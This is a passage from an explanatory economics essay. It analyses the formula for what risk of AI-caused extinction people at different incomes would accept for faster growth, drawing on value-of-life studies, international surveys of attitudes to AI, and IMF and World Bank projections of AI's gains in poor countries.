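| AI growth lasts only 20 years | 16% | 20% | 8% | 20% | 4.5% | 25% |
| Immediate singularity | 100% | 100% | 17% | 37% | 7.1% | 36% |

We get 4.7 by dividing Jones's $250,000 by the World Bank's figure for American consumption, $52,654, instead of his $40,000. This doesn't change the gain from AI but reduces what people have to lose, so every cutoff rises. The poorer country's cutoff rises by more percentage points, because the same reduction is a larger share of what its people have to lose. An error in the value of an American life therefore causes a larger error in the cutoff at $8,000.

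A lower discount rate raises the cutoff under log utility and lowers it when utility has a ceiling. Under log utility, growth keeps adding utility without limit, so a planner who cares more about the distant future gains more from AI. When utility has a ceiling, ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to it, and AI only gets them there sooner. A patient planner gains little from arriving sooner and loses more from extinction. Jones finds the same for a singularity. At γ = 2, his cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when he lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.55%, and it approaches zero as the rate does.

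In Jones's model, 10% growth also continues forever. This matters a great deal under log utility, because nearly three-quarters of the gain comes more than 50 years after deployment, when a person who started at $40,000 would be consuming almost $6 million a year. If growth returned to 2% after 20 years, the rich country's cutoff would fall from 36% to 16%, even though consumption would still be about five times what it would have been without AI. At γ = 2 the change hardly matters, because most of the benefit arrives within those 20 years.

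The widely quoted one-in-three gamble therefore depends on log utility, on very fast growth lasting for decades, and on people continuing to benefit from that growth at incomes that few have ever had. The high cutoffs at $8,000 depend less on how long the growth lasts, at least when γ is 1.5 or 2, because the first 20 years of growth are worth so much to people who start at that income.

### What people in richer and poorer countries think of AI

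If people judged AI by the formula, those in poorer countries would be more willing to accept its dangers. The large international surveys can't test this directly, because none of the questions below is about the chance of extinction someone would accept. They measure how hopeful or worried people are about AI, and a worried person may be thinking about jobs or false information.

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries that asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 50% in the United States and Italy, 31% in Kenya, 24% in Nigeria and 19% in India. These figures fit the prediction, but the share was also 48% in Brazil, which is much poorer than the United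 States, and only 16% in South Korea, which is rich.

People in the poorer countries are slightly less worried about AI. The median share who are mainly concerned is 31% in the nine middle-income countries and 36% in the 16 high-income ones, while the median share who are mainly excited is about 16% in both groups. The difference in concern may partly reflect missing answers, since about a quarter of Indians didn't answer.

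Other surveys find a clearer link with income. An Economics Observatory article reports that, in Ipsos polling for Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, people in every country with a GDP per person below $36,000 expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks. The most cautious countries, such as the United States, Switzerland and Norway, were rich, although Singapore was both rich and optimistic. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 57% of people in emerging economies trust AI systems, against 39% in advanced economies.

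The most relevant survey question is from the World Values Survey, which asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, analyses provisional answers from about 41,000 people in 24 countries. It groups the countries by the values people hold, and the groups differ considerably in income. Among people who gave an opinion, 66% were favourable in a group made up of Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, and 61% were favourable in a mostly rich group that includes the United States, Japan and Sweden. The lowest figure was 57%, in a mixed group of ten countries that includes Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Peru. The mixed group was less favourable than the rich one, which suggests that income is not the main influence.

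Belief that science and technology make the world better was the strongest predictor of a favourable answer. The first group's high figure also leaves out many people who had never heard of AI.

Jones expects low-income Americans to be more willing than rich ones to gamble on AI, but comparisons within countries suggest the opposite. Poushter and colleagues find that people with less education are generally more concerned about AI than people with more. Flanders and Nungsari find that, in several of their groups, people with more education and money than their compatriots tend to see AI more favourably. Education is only a rough guide to income, and people with less schooling may expect to lose their jobs to AI while others collect the gains. If so, they would be right to want less risk, and the formula would also give them a lower acceptable risk if we lowered the growth it assumes for them.

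Where poorer countries are more hopeful about AI, the reason may not be marginal utility. The Economics Observatory suggests that people in poorer countries may see AI as a way to modernise industries and make up for a shortage of skills, that people in richer countries may know more about the dangers, and that a larger share of jobs in richer countries may be exposed to AI. On awareness, Poushter and colleagues find a correlation of 0.81 between a country's GDP per person and the share of adults who have heard a lot about AI, which is 47% in the United States and 12% in Kenya.

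Indians are also more likely than Americans to trust their own country to regulate AI effectively (89% versus 44%). Someone who trusts the regulator may believe the risk is small, which is different from being willing to accept a large one.

Attitudes can also change much faster than incomes. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. That 15-point rise is three times the gap between the high-income and middle-income countries in the 2025 survey.

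A proper test would give people at different incomes the same choice between ordinary growth and faster growth with a stated chance that everyone dies. It would also have to state how much of the growth they could expect to receive, since people who expect different benefits would give different answers even if they cared equally about survival.

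## Valuing survival where people are poor

The cutoffs for poorer countries all rely on an American estimate of the value of survival, which sets v at 6 for a year on $40,000. The utility of a year on $8,000 or $2,000 is then extrapolated along the curve, without any evidence from people who live on those incomes. When γ is well above 1, the curve gives absurd results for the lowest incomes.

### Incomes at which life scores below death

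At γ = 2, the utility formula reduces to

utility of a year = 7 − (40,000 ÷ consumption).

The score falls to zero at about $5,700, and below that a year of life scores worse than death.

People who are poor today may have better years ahead, so a fairer test adds up their whole discounted future. With ordinary growth of 2% a year and Jones's discount rate of 2%, the total is

total utility = 350 − 25 × (40,000 ÷ consumption),

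which reaches zero at about $2,900. Between $2,900 and $5,700, life today scores below zero but the future as a whole is still worth having.

The test case of $2,000 is below both lines. Its total utility is 350 − 500 = −150 without AI and 350 − 167 = 183 with AI growth of 10% a year. The cutoff is 1 − (−150 ÷ 183), or 182%. Since no probability can exceed 100%, the calculation would justify any risk, even an AI that was certain to kill everyone, because zero utility is better than −150.

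These lines also depend on the American evidence. The first rises from $5,700 to $7,000 if an American life-year is worth 4.7 years of consumption, the lower of the two estimates used earlier. Whether a life on $6,500 counts as worth living would then depend on which American estimate is used.

In 1988, the economist Sherwin Rosen identified a stricter limit, which Jones repeats in a note. A year of life should be worth at least the consumption in it, because a person who loses the year also loses that consumption. Someone who valued the year at less would accept a 1% chance of losing it in return for less than 1% more consumption. At γ = 2, the formula gives a year of life with $8,000 of consumption a value of only 0.4 years of consumption, or $3,200. A person with those preferences would accept a 1% chance of losing the year for an extra $32.

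| γ | A year of life scores below zero under | The whole future scores below zero under | A life-year is worth less than a year's consumption under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99 | $36 | $270 |
| 1.2 | $780 | $310 | $1,900 |
| 1.5 | $2,500 | $1,100 | $5,600 |
| 2 | $5,700 | $2,900 | $11,400 |

At γ = 2, even the 7 billion people in the example world fall below Rosen's limit, so their cutoff of 27% is doubtful as well. At γ = 1.5 they are above the limit, but the test case is still below it. Only log utility gives sensible answers at every income in the calculations.

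### How economists have avoided negative lives

Economists faced this problem when comparing welfare between countries, long before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Quantity and Quality of Life and the Evolution of World Inequality*, Becker, Philipson and Soares (2003) added the value of longer lives to ordinary income and called the result "full income". Between 1965 and 1995, full income grew by about 192% in developing countries and 140% in developed ones.

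In the version they published in 2005, the curvature is 0.8 and a life-year at American incomes is worth about 2.9 years of consumption, half of Jones's figure. With these values, life is just worth living at a consumption of about $350 a year, well below the average in even the poorest countries. According to a Population Reference Bureau table of their results, the rise in life expectancy was worth $1,456 a year per person in the poorer half of countries, or 47% of their income at the end of the period. In the richer half it was worth $2,076, or 11% of income. The poorer half also gained many more years of life, so the percentages don't show how the value of a single year compares between the two halves.

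Jones and Klenow's *Welfare Across Countries and Time* (2010) combines consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality into a broader index. It measures how much consumption an American would need, with American life expectancy and working hours, to be as well off as someone in another country. Many African and Latin American countries fall further behind the United States on this index than on income, because people there die younger and consumption is less equal. France reaches 92% of the American level on the index, compared with 60% on consumption alone.

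The published version of the index, *Beyond GDP?*, uses log utility with a constant of about 5, chosen to match a VSL of $6 million for a 40-year-old American. With American consumption at $40,000 per person, a year of life then has negative value only if consumption is below about $270 a year.

Both teams kept the value of poor people's lives above zero by choosing a curvature (γ) of 1 or less. Neither constant came from poor people's own choices, and neither would keep those values positive at a higher curvature. With a constant of 5 and γ = 2, a year of life lived on less than about $6,700 would have a negative value. Analysts who prefer γ = 1.5 or 2 because of the evidence on saving therefore need direct evidence on how poor people value survival.

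### Carrying the value of a life from rich countries to poor ones

Few studies have estimated the value of a statistical life (VSL) in poor countries. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) found only 26 VSL studies in the 172 countries that had been low- or middle-income at some point in the previous 20 years. None came from a low-income country, and only two were from Africa.

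Analysts therefore usually start with a rich country's VSL and adjust it for income:

VSL in the poor country = VSL in the rich country × (poor income ÷ rich income)^elasticity.

The income elasticity is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. If it is 1, the VSL is the same multiple of income everywhere. If it is above 1, the multiple is smaller in poor countries. This seems reasonable to Robinson and colleagues because poorer people must spend a larger share of their income on necessities. With an American VSL of $10 million, an elasticity of 1 gives a VSL of $500,000 for people on $2,000 a year, and an elasticity of 1.5 gives $112,000.

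Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, reviewed studies whose estimates of the elasticity ranged from 0.1 to above 2. More recent reviews recommend about 0.8 between rich countries and 1.0 to 1.2 for poorer ones.

*Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) reviews 953 estimates from 68 studies of wages in dangerous jobs. It puts the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL) at 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 elsewhere. Applying an elasticity of 1 to an American VSL of $9.6 million gives average VSLs of $6.4 million in high-income countries, $1.2 million in upper-middle-income countries, $420,000 in lower-middle-income countries and $107,000 in low-income countries. Only 190 of the estimates come from outside the United States, and they cover 13 countries,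 ten of them rich, so the figure for low-income countries is an extrapolation.

The next table compares the value of a life-year under these rules and under the AI formula. The values are multiples of a person's own annual consumption, assuming that people at every income have the same number of years left to live.

| | $40,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI formula, γ = 1 | 6 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
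| AI formula, γ = 1.2 | 6 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| AI formula, γ = 1.5 | 6 | 1.6 | below zero |
| AI formula, γ = 2 | 6 | 0.4 | below zero |
| VSL transfer, elasticity 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| VSL transfer, elasticity 1.2 | 6 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| VSL transfer, elasticity 1.5 | 6 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

Log utility gives nearly the same values as an elasticity of 1.2, the top of the range that recent reviews recommend for poorer countries. At γ = 1.5 and 2, the formula gives a poor person's life-year a lower value than even an elasticity of 1.5 would. The transfer rules can't show which value is right at $2,000, because they also extrapolate from richer people.

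### Travellers crossing to Sierra Leone's airport

Actual choices are better evidence than extrapolation. In *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life*, León and Miguel (2016) studied how travellers crossed the estuary between Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, and the country's international airport. Travellers could choose a ferry, water taxi, hovercraft or helicopter, which differed in price, duration and accident record. The helicopter took 12 minutes, but about 18 passengers died per 100,000 trips, compared with 2 to 3 for the water taxi.

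A VSL can be estimated from a traveller's choice of boat. The ferry cost $2 and took 100 minutes, including a bus ride, while the water taxi cost $40 and took 45 minutes. The average African traveller earned $29.90 an hour, so the 55 minutes saved were worth about $27 of the $38 difference in fares. The water taxi also cut the risk of death by 1.88 in 100,000. A traveller who was indifferent between the two therefore valued that reduction at the remaining $11 or so, which implies a VSL of about $560,000.

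León and Miguel surveyed 561 travellers in August and September 2012 and recorded 1,793 trips, including some the travellers had made earlier. Their statistical model also allowed for comfort, noise, crowding and the other passengers. The average value of a statistical life (VSL) was $577,000 for Africans and $924,000 for everyone else, with wide margins of error.

The African travellers were not poor: they earned about $62,000 a year on average, and 77% had a university degree. The study therefore can't show how someone earning $2,000 a year values survival, but it does show how that value changes with income among people who face the same choice. In both groups, the VSL is about nine times annual earnings, which is consistent with an income elasticity of 1. Among individual travellers, the VSL was less closely linked to income, and fatalistic beliefs explained part of the gap in VSL between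 the groups.

Nine years of earnings is also a very low value for a whole life, compared with Jones's American VSL of 250 years of consumption. The travellers expected to live another 40 or so years, so their VSL makes a life-year worth about 0.2 years of earnings. This breaks Rosen's limit for both Africans and non-Africans. Poverty can't explain the low values, since the non-Africans earned $99,000 on average.

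Mistaken beliefs about safety may explain some of it. About 60% of travellers thought the ferry was the safest option, but its death rate was higher than the water taxi's and the hovercraft's. Someone who took the ferry because it seemed safe would look in the statistics like someone who didn't value safety much. León and Miguel found similar results for Sierra Leoneans, who should know the risks better, and for experienced travellers. Those checks help only if both groups knew the accident rates.

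Poor people's choices about health imply even lower values. León and Miguel cite a study of rural Kenyans who could walk further to reach cleaner water. The extra walking implied that households would give up less than $1,000 to prevent a child's death from diarrhoea. León and Miguel also list other possible reasons for such choices, including poor information, a lack of cash and disagreements within households. If those reasons are important, the choices are a poor measure of how much people value their children's lives.

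### Asking poor people in Kenya and Ghana

The most direct evidence comes from a survey for GiveWell, a non-profit that recommends charities and must decide how much saving a life matters compared with raising incomes. In 2019 the research organisation IDinsight interviewed 1,820 adults from poor households in two regions of Kenya and two of Ghana. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Consumption averaged $751 a person a year, about a third of the level in the test case, and 56% of the respondents could not read and write.

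Interviewers used pictures to teach people about probability, then tested their understanding. Next they described a new disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years and a medicine or vaccine that would prevent 5 or 10 of those deaths. Respondents said how much they would pay for the medicine or vaccine and could spread the payments over the ten years.

The 63% of respondents who showed sufficient understanding would pay an average of $393 to cut their own risk by 5 in 1,000, which implies a VSL of 393 ÷ 0.005, or about $79,000. Different ways of analysing the answers gave VSLs from $67,000 to $90,000. A life-year was worth 3.9 to 5.3 years of consumption.

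For a group with this income, the transfer formula with an elasticity of 1.5 predicts a VSL of only $14,000. Multiplying income by 100, one of the rules Robinson and colleagues offer, gives $76,000, very close to the survey's answer. Redfern and colleagues report that people surveyed in Burkina Faso and Tanzania valued a life-year at 3.5 to 6 times GDP per person. By contrast, at $751 the AI formula gives 2.0 years of consumption under log utility and a negative value at γ = 1.2 or above.

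There are good reasons not to take the survey's numbers literally. People asked first about the larger reduction in risk offered only 48% more than people asked first about the smaller one, although the larger reduction would save twice as many lives. The VSL therefore depends on the size of the reduction in the question. The payments were also hypothetical. They would have come from the budgets of households that averaged 8.5 people, so comparing them with one person's consumption may overstate the value of survival.

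The interviewers also asked people to choose between two programmes for their community, one that saved more children's lives and one that gave $1,000 in cash to more families. On average, saving one child was worth about 91 cash transfers. But 38% of respondents (52% in Ghana) always chose to save more lives, even against 10,000 transfers. Some of them doubted that the cash would be paid out or used properly.

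Respondents' choices implied a value of only about $25,000 for the life of an adult under 40, because they cared much more about saving the young. On the survey's own basis, an adult life-year is therefore worth about 1.5 years of consumption.

GiveWell concluded that the survey did not credibly capture people's true preferences, according to a GiveWell document about its methods, but it still gave more weight to saving lives afterwards, partly because of the results. In 2025 it paid for a new round of research, which IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes. Researchers gave people time to think, reminded them that hypothetical answers tend to be inflated, and tried other techniques meant to make the answers more honest. None of these made the preferences more consistent, and the results in Kenya were close to those of 2019. About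 a quarter of respondents there said they would not give up saving one more child for any number of cash transfers.

### What the evidence does to the cutoffs

A country's cutoff can be calculated from the value its own people place on a life-year. The gain from faster growth, measured in years of local consumption, depends only on γ, the growth rates and the discount rate, not on the level of income. If people on $8,000 a year and people on $40,000 a year both value a life-year at six years of their own consumption, and AI raises growth equally for both, their cutoffs are the same for every γ.

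The earlier cutoffs therefore differ between rich and poor countries only because of the assumption that a life-year is worth fewer years of consumption to the poor. The next table shows the cutoff for several values of a life-year, again with AI growth of 10% a year.

| Value of a life-year, in years of own consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (Jones, United States) | 36% | 10% | 4.9% |
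| 5.3 (Kenya and Ghana, highest) | 39% | 11% | 5.4% |
| 3.9 (Kenya and Ghana, lowest) | 45% | 14% | 7.0% |
| 1.5 (Kenya and Ghana, community choices) | 62% | 26% | 14% |
| *AI formula at $8,000, for comparison* | *43%* | *25%* | *27%* |

At γ = 2, using the survey's value of a life-year lowers the poorer country's cutoff from 27% to between 5% and 7%, close to the rich country's. Under log utility, the cutoff changes little. The respondents were far poorer than the 7 billion people in the example world, so applying their answers at $8,000 assumes that the value of a life-year at that income lies between theirs and the American one. That assumption seems more reasonable than the formula's value of 0.4.

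The answers cause a different problem in comparisons between countries. At γ = 2, 1% of consumption adds five times as much utility at $8,000 as at $40,000. If a life-year is worth roughly 3.9 to 5.3 years of consumption at both incomes, a year of life at $8,000 must contain several times as much utility as a year at $40,000, which few people would accept.

One of the inputs has to change. γ could be lower, the surveys could overstate what poor people would pay, or the two groups could have different utility functions. Log utility avoids the conflict, since the survey values then put a poor person's life-year at 3.9 to 5.3 units and an American's at 6. A global planner has to resolve the conflict, but a country choosing only for itself can ignore it.

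### The objection that poor people's lives count for less

Even where the formula keeps every score above zero, many people will object to the claim that the poor have less to lose from extinction. Poor people's lives score lower only because the formula measures how good a life is by consumption alone, leaving out family, friendship, religion and whatever else makes life good at any income.

A similar objection caused a public dispute over the 1995 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. A chapter on the cost of climate change, whose writing was led by the economist David Pearce, relied on studies that valued a death at about $1.5 million in rich countries and at a tenth of that or less in the poorest. Several developing countries and campaigners, including Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute,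 protested that rich countries were causing the damage and then placing a lower value on the lives it took in poor countries.

Pearce defended the figures as estimates of what people would pay for their own safety, and his team kept them in the chapter. But the summary that governments approved said there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries.

Pearce's argument is reasonable for a country's own spending. If a poor country had to spend as much as a rich one to prevent each death, its people would have to give up food or schooling that they value more than the added safety. The argument fails when one group decides to take a risk that another bears, because the victims' low income then makes the harm to them seem smaller.

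Economists can remove much of the inequality by converting dollars into utility. If the VSL is $10 million at an income of $40,000 and $2 million at an income of $8,000, both deaths count the same under log utility, because a dollar is worth five times as much to the poorer person. Pearce later worked on this approach with Samuel Fankhauser and Richard Tol.

The AI formula already works in utility, so this correction can't be applied to it. The IPCC's figures implied that poor people can pay less to stay alive, which is plainly true, but the AI formula implies that their lives contain less that is worth keeping, a stronger claim that is much harder to defend.

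We can test how much the cutoff depends on valuing lost futures less in poor countries by counting every lost future at the rich country's level. The poor country's gain stays the same in the cutoff formula, but the denominator becomes the rich country's total with AI. At γ = 2, a person on $8,000 gains 83 units from AI and stands to lose 308, so her cutoff is 27%. If we count her loss as 342 units, the same as for a person on $40,000, her cutoff falls to 24%.

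| γ | Cutoff at $40,000 | $8,000, by the formula | $8,000, lives counted equally | $2,000, by the formula | $2,000, lives counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 43% | 36% | 50% | 36% |
| 1.2 | 20% | 30% | 27% | 47% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 25% | 23% | 63% | 46% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 27% | 24% | 182% | 98% |

The earlier calculation, which gave the poorer country a larger gain but changed nothing else, produced a lower figure, about 20%, at γ = 2. It added that gain to the rich person's utility without AI, so the poorer person had more to lose than the rich one, whereas here both lose the same amount.

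As in that calculation, the difference between rich and poor countries disappears under log utility if AI raises growth equally in both. At γ = 1.5 or 2, equal counting lowers the cutoff at $8,000 by only two or three percentage points.

Equal counting still gives a 98% cutoff at $2,000, so it only partly fixes the formula's failure. Much of the gain at that income comes from escaping years that the formula scores at −13, and equal counting doesn't change this gain. Cutoffs based on the survey values are much lower because the same gain is weighed against what poor people say survival is worth to them.

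Of the two corrections, survey values are appropriate for estimating what risk the people of a poor country would accept for themselves. Equal counting suits a decision-maker who believes that each person's future matters equally, however much that person would pay to keep it. Neither correction supports the formula's original cutoffs at γ = 2.

### The same argument about Covid-19 lockdowns

Governments faced a version of this choice with COVID-19 lockdowns in 2020. That April, the economists Zachary Barnett-Howell and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak argued in *The Benefits and Costs of Social Distancing in Rich and Poor Countries* that poor countries had much less to gain from lockdowns. They combined a model of the epidemic with a VSL for each country and estimated that equally effective social distancing would be worth 240 times as much in the United States as in Pakistan or Nigeria.

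They gave three reasons. Poor countries have fewer old people, who were most likely to die. Slowing infections saves fewer lives where hospitals have few beds to keep free. Poorer people are less willing to give up income for safety because they need it more.

Only the third reason depends on the falling value of extra consumption, but it has a large effect on the total. With the averages from Viscusi and Masterman, preventing a death counts for 15 times as much in a high-income country as in a lower-middle-income one. A lockdown also costs fewer dollars in Pakistan, so a ratio of total dollar benefits can't show whether it is worthwhile there. The benefits have to be compared with Pakistan's own costs. Barnett-Howell and Mobarak favoured masks, better hygiene and special protection for old people, which would cost the poor less of their income than a lockdown would.

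Later evidence weakened the medical part of the argument. In a 2022 review in *BMJ Global Health*, Andrew Levin and colleagues found that infected people in developing countries died at about twice the rate of infected people of the same age in rich countries. Old people in developing countries were also about as likely to catch the virus as young people, while in many rich countries they were less likely to. A calculation that used death rates from rich countries would therefore have underestimated the potential loss of life in poor countries, for reasons unrelated to marginal utility.

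Poor countries have younger populations, so they had less to fear from Covid-19, which mostly killed people with few years left. But extinction would kill everyone, so the average person in a poor country would lose more years of life than the average person in a rich one.

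## Estimating how much AI growth reaches poor countries

So far we have assumed that AI raises growth to 10% a year everywhere. To calculate a cutoff for a particular country, we need to estimate how fast its consumption per person would grow with advanced AI and how fast it would grow without it. In a poor country, growth with AI would probably be lower than in the United States, and growth without it would often be higher.

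### What slower AI growth does to the cutoff

The next table gives the cutoff for the country on $8,000 at several rates of AI growth. The other inputs stay the same, including baseline growth of 2% a year.

| Growth with AI | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 25% | 27% |
| 6% | 27% | 19% | 22% |
| 4% | 16% | 13% | 16% |
| 3% | 8% | 8% | 10% |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under log utility, the gain is proportional to the extra growth, so AI growth of 4% brings a quarter of the gain from growth of 10%. At γ = 2, it brings half the gain from growth of 10%, because the first few percentage points of extra growth do the most to raise people from a low income.

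If a country on $40,000 gets 10% growth from AI, the country on $8,000 would need growth of 8.2% at γ = 1, 3.4% at γ = 1.5 or 2.4% at γ = 2 to accept the same risk. At γ = 2, an extra 0.4 points of growth would be enough to make the risk worthwhile, again because the formula puts a low value on poor people's survival. With the life-year values from the survey in Kenya and Ghana, the poorer country would need growth of between 5.3% and 7.9% at γ = 2.

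### Projections by country

The most detailed projection comes from economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, start with an estimate of how much generative AI could raise productivity over ten years, then scale it for each region by three factors:

- Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that overlap heavily with what AI can do.
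- Preparedness is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation.
- Access is the availability of chips, data and software.

The factors multiply, so a low value for one reduces the gain even when the others are high. In the sector that includes most services, 67% of workers in the United States and 47% in low-income countries have exposed jobs. The United States scores 0.77 on preparedness, and low-income countries score 0.35. With equal access, productivity in this sector rises (0.47 × 0.35) ÷ (0.67 × 0.77) = 32% as much in low-income countries as in the United States.

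Cerutti and colleagues then put the productivity gains into a model of the world economy that includes trade and investment. The next table shows the resulting increase in GDP after ten years, compared with a world without AI.

| Region | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
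| Other emerging economies, mainly in Asia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Emerging economies other than China thus get 55–60% of the American gain, and low-income countries get half. If export controls or shortages halved access for both groups, their gains would fall by about one percentage point, and the American gain would be more than three times the gain in low-income countries. Better preparedness would narrow the gap but not close it.

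The size of the gains is much less certain than the ranking. Economists usually estimate the productivity gain by multiplying the share of tasks that AI can profitably take over, the saving in labour costs on those tasks, and labour's share of all costs, about 57%. Daron Acemoglu uses 4.6% of tasks and a 27% saving, which gives a gain of 0.7% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use 30% of tasks and a 40% saving, which gives 6.8%. Cerutti and colleagues chose values between these two sets.

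The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* applies the same kind of calculation to growth rates in the 2020s. In the most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth (the rate an economy can sustain) from 4.1% to 4.9% a year in emerging and developing economies, and from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced ones. In the least optimistic scenario, advanced economies reach only 1.3%. The World Bank attributes the smaller boost in poorer countries to their lower use of AI and their already faster growth.

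An extra 0.8 points a year would make an economy about 8% larger after ten years. That is well short of the World Bank's headline claim that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) is more hopeful about some poorer countries, estimating that AI could add about two points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific, according to SDG News. But UNDP also warns in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) that the gap between countries could widen, because they start from such different positions.

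Evidence from actual growth is thinner. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, compares growth in 16 industries across 56 economies between 2022 and 2023. Industries that depend on knowledge work grew faster in countries better prepared for AI. This fits the projections, but ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so it had very little time to change national output. Well-prepared countries may also have had other reasons for fast growth in those industries just after the pandemic.

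### Turning a projection into a cutoff

The IMF figures describe a one-off rise in the level of GDP, while the cutoff formula uses a growth rate that lasts forever. If AI made consumption 3% higher from now on, the country on $8,000 would accept an extinction risk of up to about 1.6% at γ = 2 and 0.5% under log utility. These cutoffs are slightly too high because the gain would take ten years to arrive.

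If the World Bank's optimistic growth rates were permanent, rich countries would accept more risk than poor ones, the reverse of the usual ranking. A country at $40,000 per person whose growth rose from 1.2% to 3.6% would accept a risk of 15% at γ = 1, 7.0% at γ = 1.5 and 4.0% at γ = 2. A country at $8,000 whose growth rose from 4.1% to 4.9% would accept 6%, 3.3% and 3.4%. The formula uses consumption per person, so population growth has to be subtracted from these rates, which could reverse the small gap at γ = 2.

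However, these projections are about AI like today's, while the extinction gamble is about a much more powerful technology. The projections are therefore more useful for estimating what share of rich countries' gain reaches poorer ones. The IMF results suggest 50–60%, and the World Bank's optimistic scenario suggests a third (0.8 points against 2.4). If advanced AI added 8 points to growth in rich countries, a country that received half of this gain would grow at 6%, and one that received a third at 4.7%.

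| Share of the rich country's extra growth | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43% | 25% | 27% |
| Half | 27% | 19% | 22% |
| A third | 20% | 15% | 18% |
| *Rich country, for comparison* | *36%* | *10%* | *4.9%* |

Under log utility, a country with $8,000 per person that gets only half the extra growth should accept less risk than the rich country. At γ = 1.5 and 2, it should still accept more risk, if the formula's value for survival is right.

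The share could be very different for advanced AI. Today's AI mostly helps with office work, which few people in poor countries do. AI that could also farm, build and sew would affect far more of their jobs. The World Bank estimates that about 25% of employment in low- and middle-income countries will be exposed to AI by 2035 if progress is moderate, and more than 50% if AI can do routine manual work. But machines that do physical work are expensive and need electricity, and the World Bank expects AI to favour countries that already have a lot of capital. Robotic factories could also be built anywhere, so poor countries might lose their main advantage, cheap labour.

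### How much of a country's work AI can do

Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, measure exposure to current AI in 141 countries. For each country, they average scores for how much of each occupation's work AI could speed up, weighted by the number of people in each occupation. Luxembourg has the highest national score, at 0.37, and Burundi the lowest, at 0.14. The share of white-collar jobs explains 91% of the variation between countries. Office and professional work accounts for 61% of jobs in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique, where 73% of workers farm.

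The scores come from ratings of tasks in Poland, and using them for other countries assumes that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere. An accountant in Maputo may do different work from one in Warsaw. The data also leave out China, which would matter for any global estimate.

Counting the jobs AI affects probably understates its effect on GDP in poorer countries. Indian white-collar workers hold 14% of jobs but earn 30% of wages, so making them more productive would add more to national income than you would expect from their share of jobs. The gains would also go first to people who are already better paid.

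High exposure can mean that AI helps workers or that it replaces them. The World Bank press release *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) gives separate figures for each. Generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones. It could make workers meaningfully more productive in 16.2% and 18.7% of jobs respectively. Poorer countries therefore have almost as large a share of jobs that AI could improve and a much smaller share that it threatens. This is more encouraging than the overall exposure scores, but the estimates don't measure whether workers will have the tools.

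### Who is using AI now

Use is much less equal than exposure. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) divides each country's share of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. Singapore scores 4.6, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2, so the average working-age person in Singapore uses Claude about 17 times as much as one in India. More than half of Indian use is for coding, compared with about a third worldwide, which suggests that a small group of technical workers accounts for much of the country's use.

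Figures that cover more than Claude show a similar gap. According to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*, two in three people in some high-income countries use AI tools, compared with about 5% in many low-income ones. Murugan and colleagues find that exposure predicts use well. A country whose exposure score is 0.10 higher tends to have 12 times as much Claude use per person, and the share of its people who use AI tends to be about 20 percentage points higher on Microsoft's measure. But exposure adds almost nothing to the prediction once we know a country's income and its share of white-collar jobs, so these figures can't show that exposure itself causes use.

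Businesses in rich and poor countries differ more in how they use AI than in whether they use it. The World Bank surveyed more than 4,200 firms in seven countries and found that firms in Kenya and Nigeria had adopted AI at rates similar to American firms. But on average, only 10% of firms in the six developing countries had more advanced uses, such as AI agents or automated workflows, compared with 24% in the United States. Better-managed firms and exporters were more likely to adopt AI.

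Missing infrastructure slows adoption too. In Sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack reliable internet. Nearly nine in ten 10-year-olds there can't read a simple text, so many future workers will struggle to use text-based AI. The World Bank expects the gap in AI use between high-income and other countries to grow from 24 percentage points in 2025 to 46 in 2035, unless adoption in poorer countries speeds up a great deal.

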